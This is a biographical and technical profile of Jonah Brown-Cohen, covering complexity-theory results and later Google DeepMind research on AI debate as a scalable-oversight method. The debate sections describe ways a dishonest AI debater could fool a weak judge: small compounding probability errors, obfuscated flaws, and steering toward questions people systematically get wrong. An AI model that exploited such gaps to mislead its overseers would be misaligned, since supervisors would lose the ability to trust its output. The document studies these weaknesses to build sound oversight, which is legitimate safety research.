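# Jonah Brown-Cohen: from theoretical computer science to AI debate research at Google DeepMind

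## Who is Jonah Brown-Cohen, and what path led to Google DeepMind?

Jonah Brown-Cohen is a research scientist at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, with a background in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication it takes to solve a problem. Since 2023, Brown-Cohen has written a series of papers on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides between them. Debate is meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. Nearly all of the papers have co-authors, most often Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate with two colleagues in 2018.

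### From Berkeley to DeepMind

Brown-Cohen's personal web page lists a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, under Prasad Raghavendra, followed by a postdoc with Johan Håstad at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, an assistant professorship at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, and then a position at DeepMind. The page has no dates.

The first firm date is summer 2018, which Berkeley gives for the thesis, *Extended Formulation Lower Bounds for Combinatorial Optimization*. In it, Brown-Cohen (2018) proved limits on two widely used families of optimisation methods. The two Swedish posts are harder to date. Chalmers' publication record, *Jonah Brown-Cohen*, lists two papers, both from 2021, one written with Håstad and Per Austrin. That suggests Brown-Cohen had reached Chalmers by about then and did the KTH postdoc sometime in the three years before.

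Brown-Cohen's arrival at DeepMind also has to be inferred from a paper's title page. The earliest clear evidence is from October 2023, when *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) listed Google DeepMind as Brown-Cohen's affiliation. By then, Brown-Cohen's research topics had already begun to shift. The bibliography *Jonah Brown-Cohen*, which lists at least 15 papers between 2015 and 2025, includes a 2023 conference paper on making decisions robust in deep reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI systems by trial and reward.

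Brown-Cohen has not publicly explained the move into AI safety. In the thesis acknowledgements, Brown-Cohen thanks the students who started at Berkeley in the same year, including Paul Christiano, one of the three people who proposed AI debate. This early connection is only weak evidence about the move, because the acknowledgement concerns graduate school and doesn't mention AI.

### Polynomial time and oracles

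Complexity theorists study how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets bigger. One problem in Brown-Cohen's thesis involves n variables, each either true or false, and a list of constraints such as "the first is true, or the second is false, or the third is false". The task is to find values that satisfy every constraint. Trying all the combinations takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, which for 100 variables is about 10³⁰, far more than any computer could get through.

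An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. For an input of size 100, n³ is only a million. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible", though an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps is also polynomial and is far too slow to use in practice.

Checking whether a proposed set of values satisfies every constraint takes much less computation than searching for one that does. Problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time make up the class NP. The debate papers try to exploit this gap between checking and finding. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras gave their motivation in slides for a 2024 conference talk: "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one."

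To apply this to AI supervision, a theorist needs a way to represent human judgement mathematically, but nobody can write down the rule by which a person decides that a paragraph is misleading. Theorists usually use an oracle, which an algorithm can query but not inspect. It takes a question, coded as a string of bits, and returns yes or no in a single step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use the oracle to represent human judgement and other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. When the judge in a debate queries the oracle, a real person has to answer, so the number of queries measures how much human labour the scheme needs.

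### Scalable oversight and the 2018 proposal

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their output, which works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts laws or contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can settle what counts as right, but paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would be too expensive.

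Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems accurately on tasks too long or too hard for people to judge directly. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) call it a core question in aligning potentially superhuman systems, or making them behave as people intend.

Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one answer in *AI safety via debate* (2018). One AI system answers a question and a second disputes the answer. They take turns making statements, then a human judge declares a winner. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), and developers can train the debaters by having them play each other repeatedly. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go in much the same way. No human could have told it which move to play, but it is easy to check who has won a finished game. Debate is meant to let humans judge a winner on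 questions in ordinary language too, even when they could not have answered the questions themselves.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from software. One debater submits a large change to a program. The other claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The second picks one step, a call to a library, and claims that the library does not behave that way. The first cites the documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can then settle the matter by looking up the version number, without having read the program.

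The formal version of this idea treats a debate as a path through a tree. Say that debaters A and B each make k moves of one bit, and that V is the judge's final check, which comes out as 1 if A wins. A is defending the claim that the answer to question x is yes. With perfect play on both sides, A wins exactly when

∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … ∃aₖ ∀bₖ : V(x, a, b) = 1.

This means that A has a first move such that, whatever B replies, A has a second move, and so on, until the final check favours A. With 20 one-bit moves each, there are 2⁴⁰ possible debates, about a trillion, and the judge sees one of them, which is 40 bits long. The judge relies on the debaters to know the rest of the tree and to exploit each other's mistakes.

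Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a polynomial-time judge can in this way settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A single written proof, without an opponent, lets the same judge settle only problems in NP. That class lies inside PSPACE, so in theory the opponent adds a great deal. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A real debater may be right but unable to find the winning reply, in which case the judge picks the liar.

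### What the proposal left for a theorist to prove

Anyone with Brown-Cohen's training would have recognised the set-up, because complexity theorists have long studied interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. Two of the field's best-known theorems concern how much such a verifier can learn. IP = PSPACE shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single all-powerful prover. The PCP theorem shows that a solution to any NP problem can be written so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a meaningful test of it. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the prover-estimator paper, in 1981 Chandra and co-authors had also studied the contest between two provers, under different terminology, and Feige and Kilian returned to it in 1997.

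IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem don't solve the oversight problem outright, because their proofs rewrite a computation as algebra, which requires seeing its inner workings. We can't see the inner workings of human judgement, so it has to be treated as a black box, or oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both theorems are false in general for computations that can consult an oracle. Competition between provers offers a way round this, because an opponent can direct the judge to the one disputed step, and the judge then needs to ask the oracle only about that step.

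In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues named four points on which the earlier theory of debate fell short. Human judgement is noisy, so a model of it should allow for random answers. It is also expensive, so a useful theorem should put a precise bound on the number of judgements a debate uses. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a real system must be able to carry out the honest strategy. Finally, lying should be harder than refuting a lie, even for a liar with far more computing power than its honest opponent.

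Each of these can be stated as a requirement on a protocol (the rules of a debate) and then proved or refuted. The central requirements are completeness, which guarantees that an honest debater defending a correct answer can win, and soundness, which guarantees that a dishonest debater defending a wrong answer can be beaten. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate addressed all four gaps, and the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate took up another, arguments that contain a flaw nobody can feasibly locate. These proofs apply to a mathematical model of debate, and experiments are needed to test whether human raters and language models resemble it closely enough.

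### The two main co-authors

Irving was an author of the original proposal and had worked at Google Brain and OpenAI before the collaboration. According to the founding announcement of Resolution, a nonprofit Irving helped start, Irving played an important early role in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback, now the standard way of training models on people's ratings, and led the teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. Irving is the announcement's first author, so this is partly a self-description.

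The doubly-efficient debate paper, dated 27 November 2023, lists DeepMind as the affiliation of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. Irving left DeepMind the following month. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving describes joining the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, as a Research Director and later becoming Chief Scientist. Irving had expected to give up technical safety research for policy advice there, and now calls that view "a bad take".

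The joint work continued. When the prover-estimator paper came out in June 2025, Irving was at AISI, and Brown-Cohen and Piliouras were at DeepMind. They had the same affiliations in February 2026, when Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) published *Debate is efficient with your time*, which counts how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. Simon Marshall of AISI, Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers University also worked on that paper.

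Later in 2026 Irving left AISI to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and to set up Resolution, which launched as Sequent. Its founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and plan to work on debate, among other subjects. Piliouras has stayed at DeepMind throughout.

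### Other papers and the current role

Brown-Cohen also co-authored several larger projects that are not closely related to debate theory. One of them, Skill-Mix by Yu and colleagues, tests whether a language model can combine skills it has learned separately. The tester draws k skills at random from a list of N and asks the model for a short text that uses all of them. The number of combinations grows very fast (a list of 100 skills yields almost four million sets of four), so the same combination is unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data.

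*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in *Nature* in October 2024, is about marking a language model's text so that it can later be recognised as machine-generated.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that at least matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It sorts the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. The paper lists Brown-Cohen among its core contributors, who appear in alphabetical order. The part closest to debate is amplified oversight, DeepMind's term for scalable oversight. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at human level, so they plan to use AI to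 help supervise systems too powerful for humans to oversee alone.

Debate remains part of that programme. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, a review of the DeepMind safety team's research, Shah and Farquhar (2026) present prover-estimator debate as the theoretical side of amplified oversight. They report that most of the effort in that area now goes into experiments on debate, which the team has not yet published. The revised prover-estimator paper of 23 July 2026 still lists Brown-Cohen at Google DeepMind and gives Irving's affiliation as Resolution. It adds Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, as authors.

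## What did Brown-Cohen prove before working on AI safety?

Up to 2021, Brown-Cohen mostly proved that no method of some broad type can solve a given problem efficiently. The PhD thesis proves this kind of limit for linear and semidefinite programs. A paper on cryptocurrencies from the same years proves a different kind, for protocols whose participants cheat whenever cheating is profitable.

### Linear programs and a small example

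A linear program maximizes a linear function, such as 3y₁ + 2y₂, subject to a list of linear inequalities. The points that obey all the inequalities form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and computers can find the best point in time polynomial in the size of the program. Many problems need yes-or-no answers, but a linear program allows fractions. The usual approach, called a relaxation, is to allow the fractions anyway, which makes the problem easier, and hope that the optimum stays close to the true one.

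A relaxation can go wrong on a constraint satisfaction problem (CSP), in which each constraint involves only a few variables. The true-or-false problem described earlier is a CSP called 3-SAT, whose constraints are clauses with three parts each. With three variables, one can write eight different clauses that use all three. Every way of setting the variables breaks exactly one of these clauses, so the best possible score is seven out of eight.

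In the thesis, Brown-Cohen describes a simple linear relaxation for such problems. Each variable xᵢ becomes a number yᵢ between 0 and 1. Each clause gets eight weights, one for every setting of its three variables, and these add up to 1 like probabilities. They must also agree with the y's, so for a clause containing x₁, the weights on settings where x₁ is true must add up to y₁. The program maximises the total weight on settings that satisfy their clause.

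The relaxation allows every yᵢ to be ½. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", it can put weight ¼ on each of the four settings in which an odd number of variables are true. Each variable is then true with total weight ½, as required, and the one setting that breaks the clause has weight zero. The other seven clauses can be handled the same way, so the relaxation has value 8 when the right answer is 7.

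Making all eight clauses share one set of weights would fix this example. In a formula with many variables, such fixes need weights for larger and larger groups of variables, so the program grows. The Sherali-Adams hierarchy is a systematic sequence of such linear programs. Semidefinite programs are more powerful, and computers can still solve them efficiently. Their unknowns are the entries of a symmetric matrix M, which has to satisfy vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v.

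### What a bound on size means

Adding variables can make a program much smaller. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all n points of a network without forming a loop. The standard description of the polytope of spanning trees has roughly 2ⁿ inequalities, one for almost every subset of the points. In 1991, Martin found a version with additional variables that needs only about n³ (Pokutta, 2026, *(Approximate) Symmetric Extension Complexity of the Spanning Tree Polytope*). Geometrically, the complicated polytope is the shadow of a simpler one in a higher dimension, called an extended formulation. The size of an extended formulation is the number of inequalities or, for a semidefinite program, the dimension of the matrix.

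A lower bound on this size holds for every choice of extra variables and inequalities. It is also unconditional, whereas most hardness results in complexity theory rest on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP. However, it covers only linear programs whose inequalities depend solely on the size of the input, so that the particular instance affects only the function to maximise. According to lecture notes for the University of Toronto's *Foundations of Communication Complexity* (2014), these bounds therefore exclude a large family of linear programming algorithms but not all of them. The bounds don't apply to algorithms that write new inequalities for each instance or that don't use linear programming.

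### Matching

The matching problem illustrates this best. Given n people, some pairs of whom are willing to work together, the task is to form as many pairs as possible. In a perfect matching, everyone has a partner. Jack Edmonds found a polynomial-time algorithm in 1965, yet the natural linear program is huge because it has an inequality for every group with an odd number of people. Each inequality requires at least one member of the group to have a partner outside it.

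Mihalis Yannakakis proved around 1990 that every symmetric linear program for matching has exponential size. A program is symmetric if, for any relabeling of the people, some rearrangement of its variables leaves it unchanged. Many natural programs are symmetric, but requiring symmetry can make a program larger. Pokutta gives the example of the permutahedron, the polytope of all orderings of n items, which needs about n² inequalities with symmetry and about n log n without. Thomas Rothvoß proved in *The matching polytope has exponential extension complexity* (2013) that every linear program for matching, symmetric or not, is exponentially large. *Markovian protocols and an upper bound on the extension complexity* (2026) reduces the size a little, with a construction that uses about 1.5ⁿ inequalities.

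In *The matching problem has no small symmetric SDP*, Braun, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2015) proved the counterpart of Yannakakis's theorem for semidefinite programs. They showed that, for some constant α > 0, every symmetric semidefinite program for perfect matching has size at least 2^(αn). The bound also holds for slightly inexact programs, up to a factor of 1 − ε/(n−1) with ε below 1. This tolerance shrinks as n grows, so the theorem doesn't exclude a small program that is always accurate to within, say, one per cent.

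The proof turns a small program into an algebraic argument that is too simple to exist. Let x_uv be 1 if u and v are partners and 0 otherwise, and let S be a group with an odd number of members. At most (|S| − 1)/2 pairs can lie inside S. From a small symmetric program that is exact, one can extract a proof of this fact of the form

(|S| − 1)/2 − Σ x_uv = g₁² + g₂² + … + μ,

where the sum on the left runs over pairs inside S and μ is a non-negative constant. The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. Because the program is small and symmetric, each g is built from functions that depend only on the pairs within some small set of people. Each g is therefore a polynomial of low degree.

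The two sides of the equation are equal on every perfect matching, but they may still differ as polynomials. Braun and colleagues therefore had to derive the equation from the basic rules of matching, which are that each person has exactly one partner and each x_uv is 0 or 1. Such a derivation could in principle require polynomials of very high degree, but their key lemma limits the degree. If a polynomial of degree d is zero on every perfect matching, that fact can be derived from the rules in degree at most 2d − 1. This step is trivial for CSPs, because the solutions are all the strings of zeros and ones, and a polynomial with no repeated variables is zero on all of them only if its coefficients are all zero.

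The last step divides the people into two groups of equal odd size, with two left over if necessary, and copies the pairing in one group onto the other. The left side of the equation then becomes −½. This gives a low-degree proof that an odd number of people can't all pair up, since a sum of squares can't equal −½. The conclusion is obvious, but Dima Grigoriev had shown in 2001 that sum-of-squares proofs of it need a degree proportional to the number of people, so the program must have been exponentially large.

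Braun and colleagues describe the theorem as a partial answer, because an asymmetric semidefinite program might still be small. Pokutta, one of the eight authors, cites only the symmetric bound for matching in an October 2026 review of related work. The same paper gives spanning trees as an example where semidefinite programs are smaller. Symmetric linear programs need about n³ inequalities, while a symmetric semidefinite program of size about n² is enough.

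### Refuting random formulas

Matching has a fast algorithm, so the theorem shows a weakness of semidefinite programs, not that matching is hard. The other theorem in the thesis concerns a problem with no known fast algorithm, and Brown-Cohen presents the theorem as evidence that none exists.

The problem is to refute random CSPs, which are formulas with m clauses drawn at random on n variables. Once the ratio Δ = m/n exceeds some constant, every assignment almost certainly breaks at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. A strong refutation algorithm must prove this for particular formulas by outputting an upper bound on the fraction of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. The bound must always be valid, and for a reasonable share of random formulas it must be below 1 by a fixed margin. Researchers have used the presumed difficulty of this task to design cryptography and to argue that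 certain learning problems are intractable.

Polynomial-time refutation algorithms for 3-SAT exist when Δ is at least about √n. Brown-Cohen and Raghavendra (2019), in *Extended Formulation Lower Bounds for Refuting Random CSPs*, showed that below this threshold linear programs need more than polynomial size. For k-SAT the bound is roughly

exp((nᵏ⁻²/Δ²)^(1/k)),

up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. For 3-SAT with a constant number of clauses per variable, this comes to about exp(n^(1/3)). With a million variables, and ignoring constants, that would be e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³ inequalities. The theorem applies to any constraint that has a disguise like the four settings of weight ¼ above. Anyone who looks at only two of the three variables sees all four combinations equally often, as if the values were random, although every setting satisfies the clause.

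Earlier lower bounds applied either to specific linear programs, such as Sherali-Adams, on random instances, or to arbitrary linear programs on constructed instances. The constructed instances contained a small hard formula and many dummy variables that appeared in no clause. Deleting the dummy variables would not work, because a single fixed formula always has a small linear program tailored to it. The earlier bounds for arbitrary programs were also weaker, because their exponent was an unspecified small constant rather than ⅓.

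To handle random formulas directly, Brown-Cohen and Raghavendra used pseudocalibration, a technique from work on finding a hidden cluster in a random network. Suppose a linear program with R inequalities certifies that nobody can satisfy more than c clauses of a formula I. Write f_I(x) for the number that assignment x satisfies. Linear programming duality then gives non-negative functions pᵢ and qᵢ such that

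c − f_I(x) = p₀(I)q₀(x) + p₁(I)q₁(x) + … + p_R(I)q_R(x).

The aim is to find weights H(x, I) that make the weighted average of the left side negative and that of the right side nonnegative. Such weights would give a contradiction, so the program couldn't exist.

A natural candidate comes from planted formulas, which are built by picking an assignment x first and then drawing only clauses that x satisfies. For these formulas, f_I(x) equals the total number of clauses, so the left side is negative. But planted formulas are a tiny fraction of all formulas, and since they are satisfiable, no correct program certifies the bound for them. Pseudocalibration spreads the weights out by writing the planted distribution as a polynomial and deleting the high-degree terms. This keeps only local statistics, in which planted and random formulas look alike.

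This change preserves the left side's average because f_I is itself a low-degree polynomial. Most of the paper deals with the right side. Brown-Cohen and Raghavendra break each pᵢ into simpler distributions, which fix a few clauses and leave the rest nearly random. They show that, for almost every x, H has a non-negative average on each of these distributions. A small error remains for each of the R terms, so the contradiction follows only if R is small.

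### Where sum-of-squares enters

The sum-of-squares hierarchy, or Lasserre hierarchy, is a particular sequence of semidefinite programs that search for proofs like the one in the matching argument, up to a given degree. Neither main theorem is a lower bound for this hierarchy. The 2015 theorem covers all symmetric semidefinite programs for matching, and relies on Grigoriev's sum-of-squares bound. Braun and colleagues also proved a result about the hierarchy itself, for a version of the travelling salesperson problem in which a journey may be longer in one direction than the other. At a level proportional to k, the hierarchy approximates this problem at least as well as any symmetric semidefinite program of size nᵏ. This result shows that the hierarchy is close to the best symmetric semidefinite program for the problem, but does not give a lower bound.

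The 2019 theorem concerns only linear programs and gives lower bounds for Sherali-Adams as a corollary. Grigoriev, Schoenebeck, and Kothari and co-authors had earlier proved the sum-of-squares bounds for random CSPs. Those bounds are numerically stronger and also rule out weak refutation, where the algorithm only has to certify that some clause must fail, but they apply only to the sum-of-squares hierarchy.

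A bound of one type also does not automatically give a bound of the other. Austrin and Risse (2022), in *Perfect Matching in Random Graphs is as Hard as Tseitin*, point out that a network without a perfect matching has an empty matching polytope, whose extended formulation has size zero. A sum-of-squares proof that no perfect matching exists can still require high degree.

### Incentives in proof-of-stake

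A cryptocurrency is a shared ledger with no central authority. Participants add transactions in blocks, each pointing to an earlier block, and under the longest-chain rule everyone builds on the longest chain they have seen. A simple lottery can't decide who adds the next block, because one person could enter it under thousands of names. Bitcoin instead uses proof-of-work, in which participants guess numbers until someone finds one that solves a puzzle, so each participant's chance of winning is proportional to their computing power. *Formal Barriers to Longest-Chain Proof-of-Stake Protocols* (Brown-Cohen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates that this guessing costs over $2 billion a year.

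Proof-of-stake gives participants influence over a blockchain in proportion to the coins they own, rather than their computing power. At each moment, a quick calculation from the existing chain determines whether a given coin's owner may add a block. Most earlier academic work on the security of these schemes assumed that an attacker controls part of the network and everyone else follows the rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead assumed that every participant will break the rules if doing so raises their revenue. They also assumed perfect clocks and instant messages, so the attacks they found don't depend on clock errors or network delays.

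The lottery has to get its randomness from the chain. So for any number of blocks D, either a coin's owner can work out whether the coin will be eligible D blocks from now, or eligibility depends on something in the last D blocks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call these properties predictability and recency, and each makes an attack possible.

Predictability helps with selfish mining, in which a participant builds blocks in secret and publishes them together. If the secret chain is longer, it displaces everyone else's recent work. This is normally risky because the others may get ahead, but a participant who can foresee the whole lottery withholds blocks only when certain to win. Someone who can foresee only their own wins still gains a statistical edge, and in every proof-of-stake protocol a participant can see at least one block ahead. In the existing longest-chain protocols that fit the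 model, a participant with any share of the coins, however small, could use this to get a larger share of the blocks.

The same foresight lets an attacker double-spend. The attacker pays for a car, collects the keys, and then releases a secret chain in which the payment never happened. Sellers can protect themselves by waiting, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that this might take several hundred blocks.

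Recency makes possible an attack that the paper calls undetectable nothing-at-stake. If eligibility depends on recent blocks, each competing branch of the chain gives participants a new draw of the lottery. A participant loses nothing by entering, so they can try to extend two branches at once. They leave no evidence if they keep each coin under a separate identity and never publish two conflicting blocks. An honest participant with a slow connection could have produced the same blocks, so the protocol can't punish the cheat without risking punishing honest participants too. In a simplified random model with enough coins, the cheat announces about twice as many blocks as an honest participant would. How much money either attack earns depends on the reward scheme, which the paper doesn't specify.

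Proof-of-work avoids these problems because the winner is whoever solves the puzzle first, regardless of what the chain contains. Nobody knows the winner in advance, and each guess counts toward only one branch. Selfish mining is still possible, but a participant needs about a third of all the computing power to profit from it.

The barriers apply to protocols that draw their randomness from the chain, so one possible remedy is to use an outside source. Ferreira and Weinberg (2021) analysed this option in *Proof-of-Stake Mining Games with Perfect Randomness*. (Weinberg also co-wrote the barriers paper.) They assumed a trusted beacon that publishes a random number in every round, and penalties harsh enough to stop anyone publishing two blocks for the same round. Under these assumptions, honest behaviour is the best policy for a participant with up to 30.8 per cent of the coins, and cheating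 is profitable at 32.5 per cent. Without the beacon, the proof-of-stake threshold is zero. The corresponding threshold for proof-of-work is about 32.9 per cent.

This is a large improvement, but it depends on perfect beacons or penalties, which Ferreira and Weinberg don't claim exist. *Proof-of-Stake Longest Chain Protocols* (2019) keeps the randomness on the chain and achieves both low predictability and security against malicious nothing-at-stake attacks. It leaves the design of strong incentives to future research.

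### Two papers from 2021

In Sweden, Brown-Cohen returned to CSPs. In *Optimal Inapproximability with Universal Factor Graphs*, first presented in 2021, Austrin, Brown-Cohen and Håstad (2023) proved that 3-SAT doesn't get easier if one fixes in advance which variables appear in which clause, leaving open only which of them are negated. Random guessing reaches ⅞ of the best possible score on average, and guaranteeing noticeably more than that remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). Feige and Jozeph, who introduced the question in *Universal Factor Graphs* (2012), had proved this only for guarantees above 77/80.

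Brown-Cohen's web page lists two early papers with Raghavendra on when CSPs and related problems are easy. *Faster Algorithms and Constant Lower Bounds for the Worst-Case Expected Error* (Brown-Cohen, 2021) studies how to estimate an average from a sample when the statistician knows how the sample was collected, for example by survey participants recruiting their friends, but the data may be whatever makes the estimate least accurate. It gives faster ways to compute near-optimal estimators of a standard type. It also gives a simple condition on the sampling process under which every estimator's error stays above a fixed constant.

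## How little human judgement does a debate need?

The 2018 theory of debate sets no limit on the honest debater's computing time, which may be exponential, or on how often the judge consults a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limited both in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. They modelled human judgement as an oracle, so they couldn't rely on the standard single-prover theorems. Their main result is that, under certain conditions, two debaters can settle any polynomial-time computation with a number of human judgements that doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

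The term "doubly-efficient" comes from research on delegating computation to untrusted machines. Here it means that an honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge does far less. The honest debater must be able to win even though the dishonest one still has unlimited computing power.

During training, a debater's own "queries" to the oracle take no human time, because the debater uses what it has already learned to predict what a person would say. After training, the debate still runs, but no person judges it. Developers trust A's output unless B points out a flaw.

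### Checking one disputed step

The simplest protocol assumes that human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose a computation M takes T steps, A claims it ends in "yes", and B disagrees.

1. A writes out the whole computation, step by step.
2. B names one step that A supposedly got wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and checks it. If the step is right, A wins. If not, B wins.

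If the true answer is "yes", an honest A can write out the true computation, which leaves B with no error to name. If the true answer is "no", A's version must contain at least one false step, because correct steps would have led to "no". An honest B runs M, compares the two versions and finds a false step. The judge asks a person at most one question, even if A wrote a billion steps.

This is a form of cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano added to debate in 2020. It lets the judge skip most of the transcript and lets anyone question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. Developers can create such a copy of a language model by removing the earlier messages from its context.

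Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol without cross-examination. A describes the state of the computation at its halfway point, B says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on the chosen half. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The judge again needs only one human answer, but has to read a full snapshot of the computation's memory in every round, and these snapshots can be long.

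### When people disagree

Real people give different answers to the same question, so the more general protocol has an oracle that says "yes" with some probability. A now claims that M ends in "yes" with probability at least ⅔. The debaters build the computation one bit at a time:

1. A states the probability p that the next bit is 1.
2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The bit is 1 if the result is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
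3. B may stop the debate and dispute p. The judge then puts that one question to many people and compares the share who say "yes" with p. A wins if the two are close, and B wins if they aren't.

If B never stops the debate, the last bit decides it. Neither side can pick convenient outcomes for the joint coin flip, because the result is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is. Each debater gets the other's number from a separate copy of its opponent, which can't adjust its choice to the rest of the debate.

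A dishonest A could still cheat by a tiny amount at every step. An error of about 1/T in each probability is too small for the judge to notice without an enormous sample, but over T steps such errors can add up to a different verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to be K-Lipschitz. This means that for every input x and every alternative oracle O′,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|,

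where the maximum is over all questions z. If the chance of a "yes" shifts by at most δ on each question, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by less than Kδ.

A computation that picks one of 100 questions at random and returns the answer has K of about 1. One that needs a "yes" to all 100 is far more sensitive. If each "yes" has probability 99.9 per cent, the final answer is "yes" about 90 per cent of the time. If each probability is one percentage point lower, this falls to 33 per cent.

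For a K-Lipschitz computation, the judge needs on the order of K² human answers because it has to detect errors of about 1/K in A's probabilities. Similarly, making an opinion poll ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many respondents. An honest A wins with probability at least ⅗ when the claim is true, and a dishonest A with probability at most ⅖ when it is false. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap.

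Without a debate, someone could run M directly and ask people at every step, which takes at most T answers. The debate therefore saves work only if K² is well below T. Ignoring constants, if T is a million, a debate with K = 10 needs 100 answers instead of up to a million, but one with K = 1,000 saves nothing.

The theorem shows that the number of human answers need not grow with the length of the task, but that number can still be large. Even for K = 1, the protocol as written has the judge collect about 20 million answers on the disputed step, because it requires A's estimate to be accurate to about 1/600. A usable version would have to tolerate much bigger errors in that estimate.

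### The caffeine example

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan to search the literature, drop any study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. This plan is the computation M. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, so that step is a query to the oracle.

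A carries out the plan and records the evidence for each decision, such as passages from a study it leaves out. Suppose A estimates a probability of ¾ that a person would call this study clearly flawed, and B stops the debate there. Human raters then judge the study. A wins if about three-quarters of them call it clearly flawed but loses if nearly all of them do, even though most raters agree with A that the study is flawed. The protocol rewards A for predicting how opinion divides, and the raters look at one study instead of the whole literature.

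In a second version, the researcher only asks the question. A must propose the plan, justify it and carry it out, and B can attack a step in any of these three stages.

### What the theorems ask of the debaters

The guarantees apply only if debater A can write out its reasoning in steps that people can judge, even if the full reasoning is far too long for anyone to read. They don't cover a model that reaches a correct conclusion but can't spell out how. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. Giving the debaters more power introduces the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw that its opponent can't feasibly find.

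The debaters must also predict human judgement very accurately on any question that might come up. The paper acknowledges that this may assume too much of AI systems, and leaves open whether approximate predictions would be enough. The model also does not account for mistakes that most people share. If 90 per cent of raters believe something false, the protocol treats 90 per cent as the right probability. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this problem as future work, since debaters might learn to steer towards questions that people systematically get wrong.

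The theorem on uncertain judgement has also been proved in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to the paper, the main purpose was to learn Lean 4. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, a forum post from the day the paper came out, Irving (2023) described the theorem as fairly simple and the paper as "just a baby step". According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version proves that the protocol is correct and counts each party's oracle queries, but not their other computing time. It takes the coin flips from an outside source. Its constants differ from those in the paper and, according to the paper, are the ones to trust.

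### Counting the bits a judge reads

In the 2026 paper *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's work differently. They define the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to always get the right answer. The debate itself can be any length.

The bound on this number comes from writing the function as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates with two inputs each. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts this or gives the address of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads log₂(size) bits for the address and three more for the values of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, the total of log₂(size) + 3 is about 23 bits, out of more than a million that the debaters wrote.

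The judge can't do much better. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, has fewer than 2^ℓ possible places to look. So if the answer can depend on any of n input bits, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

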